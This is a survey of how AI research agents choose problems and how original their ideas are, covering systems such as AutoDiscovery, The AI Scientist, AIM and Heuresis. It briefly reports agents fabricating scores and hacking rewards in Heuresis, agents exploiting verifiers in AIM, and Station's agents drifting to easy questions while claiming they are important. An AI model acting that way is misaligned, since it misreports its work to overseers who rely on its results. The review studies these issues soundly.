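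A third test of OMNI had no fixed list of tasks. In AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed tasks throughout training and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not yet pick up the apple. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. OMNI's agents learned more tasks than the agents in the two baselines. But the baselines chose tasks of up to ten steps at random, and most of those tasks were too hard. Some of OMNI's advantage may therefore come from proposing easier tasks rather than more interesting ones.

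A growing archive soon becomes too long for a language model to read at once. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a successor to OMNI, therefore shows the model a small batch of related tasks and has it invent a new one. The program then retrieves the most similar tasks from the whole archive and asks a model whether the new task is interesting compared with them. That model judges whether the difference matters, whereas novelty search would measure the distance between the tasks.

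### Bayesian surprise in AutoDiscovery

Agarwal and colleagues doubt that a model's opinion of what is interesting can guide a search. They see no clear standard for a model to imitate, because human scientists often disagree about what is interesting. Their system, AutoDiscovery, therefore relies on surprise, which it measures as the change in its language model's beliefs after an experiment. They chose surprise partly because Shi and Evans found in 2023 that improbable combinations of ideas often predict scientific impact.

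To measure the model's belief, AutoDiscovery asks it n times whether a hypothesis is true and counts the "true" answers, k_prior. It then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis, shows the model the results and asks n more times, which gives k_post. It turns the counts into Beta distributions. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, using two numbers a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it becomes narrower as the numbers grow. The two distributions are

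before: Beta(1 + k_prior, 1 + n − k_prior)

after: Beta(1 + k_prior + k_post, 1 + (n − k_prior) + (n − k_post)).

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's posterior distribution from its prior, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. AutoDiscovery counts a surprise only if there is also a belief shift, meaning that the mean crosses 0.5 or moves onto or away from exactly 0.5, so a result that only makes the model more confident in what it already believed does not count.

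In the main experiments, n was 30. Suppose the model answers "true" 6 times before the experiment. The first distribution is then Beta(7, 25), with a mean of 7/32, or 0.22. If the model answers "true" 27 times afterwards, the second distribution is Beta(34, 28), with a mean of 34/62, or 0.55. The divergence is about 7.6, and AutoDiscovery records a surprise because the mean has crossed 0.5. If the model answers "true" only 20 times afterwards, the second distribution is Beta(27, 35), with a mean of 0.44. The divergence is still about 3.6, but AutoDiscovery records no surprise because the mean has stayed below 0.5.

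The second outcome looks odd because the model now answers "true" two times out of three, but the earlier answers still count and keep the mean below 0.5. The mean reaches 0.5 only when k_prior and k_post add up to n. Firm beliefs are therefore hard to overturn: a hypothesis that starts with 6 "true" answers needs at least 24 afterwards, and one that starts with none needs all 30. If the model starts with exactly 15 "true" answers, any later count except 15 registers as a surprise. The breast cancer hypothesis about PIK3CA and TP53 started at an average of about 0.50, so under this rule a much smaller change than the reported one might have counted as a surprise.

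Surprises also determine where the agent looks next. AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new hypothesis grows out of an earlier one, and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It starts at the root and moves down the tree, at each step choosing the branch with the highest score.
2. At the chosen hypothesis, the language model reads all earlier experiments on that branch and proposes a new one.
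3. The agent runs the experiment and records 1 for a surprise or 0 for none.
4. It updates the totals for every hypothesis between the new one and the root.

The score of a branch that starts at hypothesis H is

UCT(H) = (number of surprises in the branch)/N(H) + C × √(2 ln N(parent)/N(H)),

where N is the number of visits and C is a constant that sets how much the agent explores. Suppose that C is 1 and a parent has had 25 visits. One branch has produced 8 surprises in 20 visits, and another has produced 1 in 5. The first scores 0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97, and the second scores 0.20 + 1.13 = 1.33. The agent goes to the second branch, which has done worse so far but which it has explored less. With C at 0 it would have stayed with the first. A further rule, called progressive widening, lets a hypothesis have more direct successors only as its visits increase, so the agent does not pour its whole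 budget into one part of the tree.

Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. They compared it with four other search methods that used the same agent, language model (GPT-4o) and definition of surprise. One proposed every hypothesis independently, one followed a single line of experiments, and two searched a tree but explored less. AutoDiscovery found 5–29 per cent more surprises than these methods and did best on 17 datasets. Since all the methods searched for the same kind of surprise, this result supports AutoDiscovery's tree search but can't show whether surprise is worth pursuing.

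Agarwal and colleagues had three annotators judge each hypothesis, and 67 per cent of the findings that surprised the model also surprised the annotators. Among annotators who knew the subject well, the figure was 62 per cent. The team recruited the annotators through the online platform Prolific and describes them as domain experts, though the criterion was a master's degree or doctorate in any scientific or technical field. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis.

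For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues ran the same tree search with three other rewards, which came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
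| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Asking the model whether it is surprised works very badly, while comparing its beliefs before and after the evidence works fairly well. But people rated the findings about equally interesting and useful whichever reward the search had used. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that "interesting" and "useful" are too vague to guide a search. The same results could also mean, less favourably, that Bayesian surprise finds things people did not expect but not things they care about more.

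In many of the surprises, the data did not support a hypothesis that the model had rated likely to be true. Such a result can be valuable, but it can also come from a faulty analysis, since coding errors often produce unexpected results. To check for this, two annotators examined 175 experiments on one dataset and judged about 98 per cent of the implementations faithful to the plan. Agarwal and colleagues still warn that the model sometimes invents variables that the dataset does not contain, and that a language model's surprise is only a proxy for novelty to people.

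### How good is a model's judgement?

OMNI relies on a language model's taste, and so do research agents such as The AI Scientist, which rates its own ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research. The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test's designers had not thought of. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair a researcher preferred.

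The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent when it had less time to reason. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would be right 77 per cent of the time. The other models did no better than chance, and the lowest score was about 41 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

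Baig and colleagues found two biases that explain some of the errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. With the question removed, accuracy on pairs that answered the same question rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs. The benchmark has 92 pairs in total, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is too much to rank the models reliably.

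The human figure also needs careful interpretation. When the researchers first scored the proposals on their own, two of them preferred the same one only 53 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the text. After the discussion, overall agreement was no higher, at 49 per cent, and it reached 68 per cent only for judgements in which a researcher then reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from these judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. The 77 per cent therefore describes unusually clear cases, and two researchers would agree on an ordinary pair of proposals only about as often as by chance.

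Nobody carried out the 135 proposals to see which would lead to good research, so a model that disagrees with the researchers is not necessarily wrong. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that both the people and the models had been rushed. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web.

Choosing experiments and judging proposals are different skills, and a model could be excellent at investigating a question but poor at deciding whether it is worth asking. *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research taste, separates strategic taste, which is choosing what to study, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to study it. Somebody who chooses experiments already has a question, sees each result and can correct a mistake with the next experiment. The results also show which choices were good, regardless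 of other researchers' opinions. A test of choosing experiments could therefore score the results directly, using the same program to run every model's experiments so that programming skill does not affect the comparison. A judge of proposals has only the text, and the benchmark by Baig and colleagues scores the judge against people who often disagree.

An agent can avoid part of this difficulty when experiments are quick. AutoDiscovery needs an average of 75 seconds per hypothesis, so it can run the test and then judge the result. An agent whose experiments each take weeks has to choose among proposals before it has any results, and most models in *TASTE* did no better than chance at that task.

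## How do research agents choose their own problems today?

The AI Scientist, which writes complete machine-learning papers, chooses its problems by having a language model collect and rate ideas. A person starts the first version (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) by supplying a code template, a small working program that trains a standard model. One template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. Every idea has to build on the supplied program, although Lu and colleagues describe the agent as "free to explore any possible research direction".

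Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) give more detail in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. The agent chooses ideas as follows:

1. The language model reads the archive of earlier ideas, sometimes with review scores for those it has already turned into papers, and proposes a new one.
2. It writes a summary and an experimental plan, and rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.
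3. It criticises and revises the idea over several rounds.
4. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for up to ten rounds, and discards the idea if it is too close to existing work.

Open-endedness research inspired this archive, but the archive is not divided into cells, and the agent does not measure how different the archived ideas are from one another. The model reads them and has to come up with a different one. It also rates its own ideas on all three scales, including novelty. These ratings are a weak basis for choosing among ideas, since most models judged proposals poorly in *TASTE*.

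The wording of the prompt probably matters as much as the ratings. *The AI Scientist* has the model act as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared several methods of generating ideas, all using the same language model, GPT-5.4. The AI Scientist's ideas were the most feasible and the least original, while a method whose prompt asks for unconventional ideas produced the most original and least feasible ones.

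After choosing an idea, the agent runs up to five experiments, writes a paper and has a second program review it, for less than $15. It then adds the idea and the review to the archive and can start again. The 2024 paper has "Open-Ended" in its subtitle because of this loop, although Lu and colleagues say only that the agent can run this way "in principle". In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the senior authors, still described endless discovery as something that more research could make possible.

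### The AI Scientist without a template

The 2026 paper adds a template-free mode, which Lu and colleagues call more open-ended. The agent first writes a short proposal, similar to a paper's abstract, and searches the literature as it writes. It then writes its own code. A person still names the area of machine learning.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) prompts its model to "think out of the box" and to propose research that an academic laboratory could afford and that could lead to papers at top conferences. But the prompt still requires ideas to start "from the provided codebase".

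The agent has more choice of data than before. Its prompt lists ten example datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository, and the agent can write the code to load the ones it wants. If a dataset isn't on Hugging Face, a person has to download it and add instructions. In a run on how to stop image classifiers from relying on shortcuts, the agent first built a dataset of coloured digits, then added photographs of faces and later of birds.

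Each project goes through four stages. The first ends when a basic prototype works, and the second ends when training has stabilized and the code has run on at least two datasets. The third stage runs the main experiments, and the fourth tests what each component contributes. Both end when their computing budgets run out. No experiment may take more than an hour. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising experiment as the starting point for the next.

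Lu and colleagues tested this mode on a workshop about the limitations of deep learning at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave the agent the workshop's theme and filtered the results by hand at each stage, checking whether the idea fitted the workshop, the code did what the idea required, and the formatting was correct. They chose three papers to submit and did not edit them. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones.

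One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33. This was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper. Lu and colleagues withdrew it because they had decided beforehand to withdraw every AI-generated submission. The other two papers fell short. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference, and the team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

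Lu and colleagues point out that without the filtering the agent would have written the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. One in three is therefore not the agent's success rate. People also helped choose the problems, because they rejected ideas that didn't suit the workshop.

For larger comparisons, Lu and colleagues use an automated reviewer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 66 per cent for conference papers from 2025. An earlier experiment with two human committees gave the same figure. The automated reviewer scores only finished papers, so it can influence which problem an agent chooses only through the scores of earlier papers.

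### IDEAgent searches for ideas that are both good and different

Some newer systems apply quality-diversity search directly. *Heuresis* (2026) includes MAP-Elites and Go-Explore among its six strategies for research agents. *IDEAgent* (July 2026) treats writing research ideas as a quality-diversity search. It argues that existing systems improve either quality, which produces many versions of one idea, or diversity, which produces many ideas that are trivial, unsound or unclear.

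IDEAgent develops ideas in lineages, with each version descending from an earlier one. Language-model agents criticise an idea on several criteria, then repair its faults and refine it. To keep ideas different, the system compares each one with completed ideas, their ancestors and rejected proposals. These comparisons replace a fixed descriptor, so nobody has to list the possible topics and methods beforehand. Keeping a record of rejected proposals also helps the system avoid repeating bad ideas, whereas MAP-Elites keeps no record of a candidate that loses its cell.

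*IDEAgent* introduces a measure called Yield to evaluate the results. Yield is the size of the largest set of ideas that all meet a minimum quality score and all differ from one another, so twenty rewordings of one excellent idea would have a Yield of 1. Suppose an agent writes five ideas that score 8, 7, 7, 6 and 4, and the minimum is 6. The fifth idea scores too low to count. If the second is too similar to both the first and the third, and there are no other overlaps, the largest set is the first, third and fourth ideas, and the Yield is 3.

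On 32 topics from eight areas of computer science, IDEAgent's Yield was 3.89 times that of the best competing system. It also had a Yield above zero on eight times as many topics. With only 32 topics, the competitor can have produced an acceptable idea on at most four. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the minimum standard for an acceptable idea, and a lower one might have narrowed the gap. Yield also measures ideas before anybody has tried them.

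In IDEAgent, people set the topic and the minimum quality. Agents write and select the research questions within that topic, so the system's diversity is in the problems it poses.

### AIM searches over ideas instead of code

AIM, short for Agentic Idea Manager (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), also keeps a collection of ideas, but uses them to solve a problem that somebody else has set. It is designed to avoid a weakness of agents that search over code by repeatedly altering and testing a program, which is that they may run most of their experiments on versions of the same approach. AIM instead chooses which written idea to test and gives it to a separate coding agent.

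In their notation, x is an idea, g(x) the program that implements it, and v the verifier that scores the program. The value of the idea is then

f(x) = v(g(x)).

AIM searches for the idea with the highest f(x) while keeping the total cost of its experiments within a budget N. People set both v and N before the search starts, so its objective is fixed.

In each round, AIM groups its ideas into clusters and ranks both the clusters and the untested ideas in them. The ranking accounts for earlier scores, how little evidence there is and how new an idea is. For each coding agent, AIM then chooses whether to exploit or explore, once for the cluster and once for the idea. Afterwards, it adds new ideas to the pool by refining good ones, combining several, repairing failures or starting from scratch.

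In one task, AIM had to select training data that would raise a language model's score on a benchmark. By the third round it had 33 ideas in four clusters, and it assigned two coding agents to the top cluster. One tested the highest-ranked idea, a refinement of the best so far, and scored 0.119. The other tested the idea ranked fifth of six and scored 0.377, which equalled the best result. Choi and colleagues picked this example to show why AIM needs both actions, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the rankings are.

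An auditor checks every result before it can influence the search. It discards solutions that are trivial, miss the task or exploit the verifier, though their cost still counts. When the coding agent has built something other than the chosen idea, the auditor rewrites the idea to match the program, so that AIM does not credit the score to an untested idea.

Choi and colleagues compared AIM with other research agents on ten tasks. On five tasks about making programs faster, AIM averaged 67.0 per cent and the next best system, ScientistOne, averaged 65.4. On five longer tasks, the averages were 55.8 and 50.9. About two thirds of AIM's lead on the longer tasks came from the data-selection task. AdaEvolve, which searches over code, beat AIM on that task by 82.7 to 61.8. Choi and colleagues suggest that gradually improving one recipe helps more on this task than trying new approaches.

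They also calculate when searching over ideas should help. Suppose that there are K distinct approaches, of which G can come close to the best possible result, and that nothing indicates beforehand which ones they are. A search that tries C approaches finds at least one of the good ones with probability

P = 1 − (number of ways to choose C from K − G) / (number of ways to choose C from K).

If 2 of 20 approaches are good, an agent that tries 5 has a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one good one, and an agent that tries 10 has a 76 per cent chance. If 10 of the 20 are good, 5 tries give a 98 per cent chance, and the agent would do better to spend the rest of its budget on improving its code. The calculation assumes that the coding agent implements every idea faithfully, because a poor implementation would make a good idea look bad.

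Praxist, which spreads research plans over a grid of cells, has a similar division of labour (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026, *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*). Language models review each round and decide which directions to continue, stop, validate or explore, but people set the number of rounds and the evaluator. Li and colleagues call their five case studies open-ended. Two of them are landing a rocket and rescheduling jobs in a workshop, both hard engineering problems with a goal that people chose.

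### Systems from autumn 2026

Fujimura's October system lets the agent choose much more of the problem. Its instructions asked for questions about applying a new technology to a societal problem, but did not name a field or dataset. After the development runs described earlier, Fujimura froze these instructions and reported all five further runs.

In each run the agent listed at least six recent technologies, looked for problems outside computer science that they might help with, and wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions. It discarded a question if, for example, its answer followed from the definitions or could not be checked against public data. It scored the candidates for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, and chose mainly by total score. Feasibility was only a minimum requirement. A second model then criticised the top five. In every run its comments changed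 how the agent studied its chosen question, but not which question it chose.

The five runs produced 77 candidates across nine societal fields but repeatedly used the same material. All five listed AlphaEarth, a set of numerical summaries of satellite images, and four of the five final papers used such summaries. Each run's first idea was about heat. Fujimura attributes the repetition partly to the instructions, because few recent technologies have both public outputs and public data to check them against. The model's tendencies probably contributed too, but Fujimura didn't vary the model in these runs. Reviewers from two other model families rated the papers at or near workshop level, with low novelty.

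Agents in Station, the simulated scientific community, choose their own research directions within a question that people set. Du and Chung were concerned that agents without a score would drift towards easy questions and then claim they were important. They call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is best. So each agent must submit a research proposal to a supervising agent and keep to it for a set period. Every 50 rounds, a language model also reassesses the agent's direction, often from the viewpoint of a human researcher in the field.

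These measures helped but did not stop the drift. In one task, agents had to find out whether a game-playing network makes plans, without seeing the published findings. They recovered 75.8 per cent of those findings with both measures and 57.9 per cent without them. In another task, about how networks represent time, agents often worked on improving the networks' memory instead, probably because memory performance is easy to measure, even though nobody had given them a score to raise.

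Du and Chung also asked an author of the paper on planning to rate 24 proposals that went beyond its findings. Three quarters received 1 or 2 out of 5, because they dealt with details that would explain little about the main question. The ratings are the opinion of one person, who had already decided what mattered in that study.

Companies are also investing in these methods. Kenneth Stanley, who developed novelty search with Lehman, now leads a team of nine at Lila Sciences, which runs automated laboratories. According to the company's *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), the team wants to build an endless loop of hypotheses and experiments. Its current projects include finding mRNA medicines and making quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics. The company expects people to keep setting priorities and allocating resources.

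### Who decides what

The table shows who makes each decision. "People" includes both the developers and the users of a system.

| System | Field or question | Data | Evaluator | Budget | End of the run | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, with template | People, through the template | People, in the template | People: a program that follows conference guidelines | People: 5 experiments per idea, 2 hours each | People: after the paper and its review | The question and experiments, within the template |
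| The AI Scientist, template-free | People name the area | Shared: the agent picks from public data, and people add more | People: the same kind of program, plus selection by hand for the workshop | People: a computing budget, 1 hour per experiment | People: a rule for each stage | The question, method and code |
| IDEAgent | People name the topic | None: it writes ideas only | People: a minimum quality | – | – | The ideas |
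| AIM | People set the task | People | People: a fixed verifier | People: 60 or 300 experiments, 6 to 24 hours | People: when the budget is used up | The approach, and how to divide the budget into rounds |
| Praxist | People set the task | People | People: an external evaluator | People: agents per round and number of rounds | People: after the last round | The approach |
| Station | People set the question | People | Agents during the run, people's criteria afterwards | People: 300 rounds | People: after round 300 | The direction under that question |
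| Fujimura's system | People set the area in a sentence or two | The agent, from public data | Shared: the agent scores its own questions, and another model reviews the paper | People: 12 hours for a draft, 2 for revision | Shared: the agent, before a deadline | The question, data and method |
| AutoDiscovery | People, by choosing a dataset | People | People: the formula for surprise | People: up to 500 hypotheses | People: when the budget is used up | Every hypothesis |

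(*IDEAgent*'s abstract does not give a budget or a stopping rule.)

AIM and Praxist choose how to reach a goal but not the goal itself. Station's agents have more freedom, and AutoDiscovery, The AI Scientist and Fujimura's system can all choose a question that nobody had in mind. None of these systems sets its own budget, and only Fujimura's agents have much influence over what counts as a good question.

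The term "open-ended" does not reliably indicate these differences. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) gives agents the central question of an unpublished paper and has that paper's authors grade the answers. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (November 2026) expects open-ended agents to eventually propose their own problem domains, benchmarks or measures of success. None of the systems it discusses fully does this. It describes AutoDiscovery as the closest, although people still supply the datasets.

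Fujimura's agents could also decide when they had done enough, as long as they met the deadline. Two of them submitted their first drafts about 17 minutes before the deadline, while another submitted its draft five and a half hours early.

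## Do these searches find original and better research?

Developers usually test a new research agent on tasks they chose themselves, so their results reveal little about which search method works best. *Heuresis* makes a more even comparison. It runs six search strategies on the same machine-learning problems and compares the quality, diversity and novelty of their ideas. The strategies are:

- Greedy search, the baseline, which builds on the best result so far.
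- MAP-Elites and Go-Explore, the two strategies based on archives.
- Islands, an evolutionary strategy. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) describes a version in which several searches run in parallel, each with its own archive, and occasionally exchange their best programs.
- Curiosity and Omni, which *Heuresis* calls divergent. Curiosity methods usually reward outcomes that a model fails to predict. Omni presumably follows OMNI and its language-model judge.

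The agents worked in three domains: pretraining language models, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model). Quality is how well an idea performs when an agent carries it out, diversity is how much the ideas differ from one another, and novelty is how much they differ from earlier research. An agent that tries dropout, weight decay and early stopping, three standard ways to keep a network from memorising its training data, has diverse ideas but no novel ones. An archive that records only the agent's own attempts can't detect this lack of novelty. Curiosity rewards have a similar weakness. *CURIO* (2026) added one to an agent's training and increased the diversity of its code on two mathematical problems, but warns that a large prediction error does not by itself establish novelty.

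Across 3,222 scored runs in *Heuresis*, no idea was rated "Original", and only a few had no more than "Minor Similarity" to prior work. These more novel ideas never scored close to the best known recipes, and only one reached a top ten by quality across all six strategies and three domains.

*Heuresis* concludes that the strategies can steer ideas towards quality or novelty but do not expand the frontier between the two, which is the set of ideas that no other idea beats on both measures. Suppose a known recipe scores 9 for quality and 1 for novelty, and an unusual idea scores 4 and 6. A strategy that favours novelty will produce more ideas like the unusual one, but expanding the frontier would require an idea that scores, say, 8 and 6. According to the stepping-stone argument, weak but unusual ideas will sometimes lead to such finds. That did not happen here, though the searches may have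 been too short.

Some of the scores were also false. *Heuresis* confirmed 40 fabrications in 1,628 scored runs, or about 2.5 per cent, among a variety of reward-hacking techniques. In a search with an archive, an undetected fabrication can affect later results. In MAP-Elites, for example, a fabricated high score would take over its cell, keep out genuine results and serve as a parent for later ideas. The team had to detect such cases to keep the search on task.

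Other evaluations also find few novel results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) counted 3 novel solutions among 252. The share was higher, by a lower standard, for *CodeScientist*, an agent that searches over combinations of research papers and blocks of code. It returned 19 discoveries from hundreds of experiments. Evaluators judged 6 of them at least minimally sound and incrementally novel after outside review, a code check and replication attempts.

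### Does variety improve performance?

Varied ideas can be useful without being original, because an agent that tries several known methods may find one that suits its task. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) studied this on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. They analysed 11,000 trajectories, each the record of one agent's attempt at one task. The agents used six language models.

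An agent in this study starts with up to five ideas. Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded which kind of model each idea would train, such as a decision tree or a convolutional network, and measured diversity by Shannon entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where p₁ is the share of ideas that use one kind of model, p₂ the share that use another, and so on. Five ideas of the same kind have an entropy of 0. If three ideas share a kind and the other two each have their own, the entropy is 1.37. Five different kinds give 2.32.

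Agents with more varied ideas won Kaggle medals more often. A medal requires ranking high enough among the human competitors. But the agents formed two clusters according to their language model. Those with stronger language models planned to use an average of 3.5 kinds of machine-learning model in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the others. The stronger language models may also write better code, so the correlation does not show that more varied ideas led to more medals.

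Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the tasks, with ten runs per task and DeepSeek R1 as the only language model. They asked the normal agents for different ideas and gave them a description of their earlier ones. They asked the low-diversity agents for similar ideas. This reduced diversity as intended, raising the share of tasks on which an agent planned no more than two kinds of model from 40 to 70 per cent. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with greedy search and by 8.4 points with Monte Carlo tree search.

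About half of this loss came from two competitions on converting written text, such as dates, into the words a person would say. The low-diversity agents kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other methods that they could get to work. So diversity helped partly because it gave agents other options when they couldn't implement one method, and agents that program better should need it less. The experiment also only reduced diversity below its usual level, so it does not show that an agent with even more varied ideas would win more medals.

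*FML-bench* compares whole search strategies and finds less benefit from variety. Six agents worked on 18 machine-learning tasks, with three runs per task and 100 experiments per run. All six used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same tools for editing and running code, so differences in their scores should come from how they searched. The score is the improvement over a starting program, as a share of the range between the worst and best possible results. For example, raising accuracy from 60 to 79 per cent scores 0.19.

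The AI Scientist-v2, which searches a tree of experiments, averaged 0.193. Autoresearch, a greedy agent that keeps a change only if it improves the result, averaged 0.192. OpenEvolve, which uses MAP-Elites, averaged 0.151.

*FML-bench* attributes the near tie to differences between tasks in how often small changes help. A greedy agent can keep improving its program when small changes often help, without spending experiments on uncertain alternatives, but it gets stuck when they rarely help because it discards every change that doesn't bring an immediate gain. To test this, the team built an agent that starts greedily and switches to developing several of its best programs in parallel once its results stop improving. This agent averaged 0.208. Autoresearch came first on the tasks where small changes often helped but sixth on the others, where broader search did better.

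This evidence is tentative because the team sorted the tasks after the main runs, and the adaptive agent's lead is small compared with the differences between tasks. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* also suggests that no search strategy is best everywhere, because it finds that how well a strategy performs depends on the operations the agent uses to change its programs.

In *FML-bench*, an agent's final score had almost no correlation with the number of distinct program families it tried (0.01) and a weak positive correlation with the greatest distance it moved from the starting program (0.12). OpenEvolve tried the most families relative to its number of valid experiments, but it stayed closest to the starting program. An archive can therefore contain many different programs even when the search covers only a small area.

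These results need not contradict the MLE-bench experiment, which changed the variety of an agent's first few plans. *FML-bench* measured variety over a whole run. An agent may benefit from a few different starting points and then do best by concentrating on one of them.

### New compared with what?

In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) borrow the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to the agent that has them and ideas that are new compared with everything people have recorded. They measured both kinds of novelty on ten MLE-bench competitions. For the second, they compared the agents' ideas with 877 to 3,747 public code notebooks per competition.

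By this standard, the agents' solutions were more novel than those of medal-winning humans but performed worse. The reference material differs from that in *Heuresis*, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the shortage found there. A method that is well known in the research literature can be new to one Kaggle competition. The human winners had also submitted their notebooks after the competition ended, when they could see and copy what had worked for others.

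Within a run, the agents' ideas became less new to them as they moved from exploring to refining, and novelty had no reliable link with performance. Bhushan and colleagues also checked their measures against people's ratings of 300 attempts. GPT-5's novelty ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.73, and a simple distance to the nearest earlier attempt, similar to the score in novelty search, correlated at 0.64. Both measures can detect a change of approach fairly well, but this check covered only novelty to the agent itself.

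*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compares agents with the research literature on a much larger scale. Its agents generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas from 12 fields, using five methods (including The AI Scientist's) and five language models. Each agent started from five related papers, and all but the simplest method could search for more. The prompts asked for novel ideas.

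AI ideas were more alike than human papers in every field except mathematics. A program converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lay close together. The average distance between two AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, which is 7.5 per cent less than the 0.599 for human papers. Using several language models would increase variety only a little, since ideas from different models were still closer together (0.570) than human papers.

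The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers. Their average distance was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. Some of the gap probably comes from this choice of comparison, because the agent had all five papers as input, while a human paper can cite one in passing and study something quite different.

Asking for originality more forcefully had a mixed effect. Agent Laboratory, one of the five methods, prompts for ideas that are "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas moved furthest from the starting papers, at 0.382, but were the most similar to one another. Agents can apparently all move away from the starting papers in the same direction. None of the five methods, as Tang and Yang describe them, divides an archive into cells to prevent this.

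The agents mostly kept the problems in the starting papers and changed how to study them. A language model classified 90.4 per cent of their ideas as introducing a new method, but only 10.5 per cent as asking a question that was missing from the starting papers. This may be the most important finding for a search over research directions. New questions were more common in sociology and business, where events regularly create new problems to study.

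Tang and Yang also estimate that the AI ideas would have less impact, based on how often people cite similar papers. This evidence is weak because, when they tested the estimate on human papers, its correlation with their actual citations was only 0.155.

### Proofs of problems that people posed

Meanwhile, AI has produced highly original work on problems that people had posed. Bhushan and colleagues mention an OpenAI report that one of its models made substantial progress on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Larger results followed in autumn 2026. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the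 proof uses a completely new construction.

Agents have also succeeded in AI research itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers.

A solution to an open problem in mathematics has to contain something new to the literature, and a proof checker can confirm that it is correct without judging its novelty. In pretraining, one of the domains in *Heuresis*, a known recipe counts as a success if it gives the best score, and people have spent years tuning such recipes. An agent capable of original work could therefore have little reason to attempt it in pretraining.

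People chose the domains in *Heuresis* too, so the results cannot show how well its agents would choose a problem. They do show that giving an agent a problem is not enough to make its answer original, and that originality depends partly on whether the problem already has good answers.

### Why are original ideas rare in these searches?

Weaker models are part of the explanation. Four of the five models in Tang and Yang were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. But the fifth and strongest, GPT-5.4, produced a narrower range of ideas than any of the others.

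Newer models do better but differ widely. In October 2026, *rTaste* gave six models recent papers on language processing, and the models proposed 415 experiments of their own. AI judges rated 194 of these sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of all the experiments that went beyond a paper in a non-obvious way, including those that failed the other tests. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed few of them, but the judges recommended a larger follow-up study more often for their experiments than for the two GPT models'. So originality does not simply increase with a model's general ability.

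The models also tended to produce similar ideas. Of the 415 experiments, 44 per cent matched an entry in the lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written separately. For one paper, every agent and team that used one of the four larger models began with the same check of the paper's argument.

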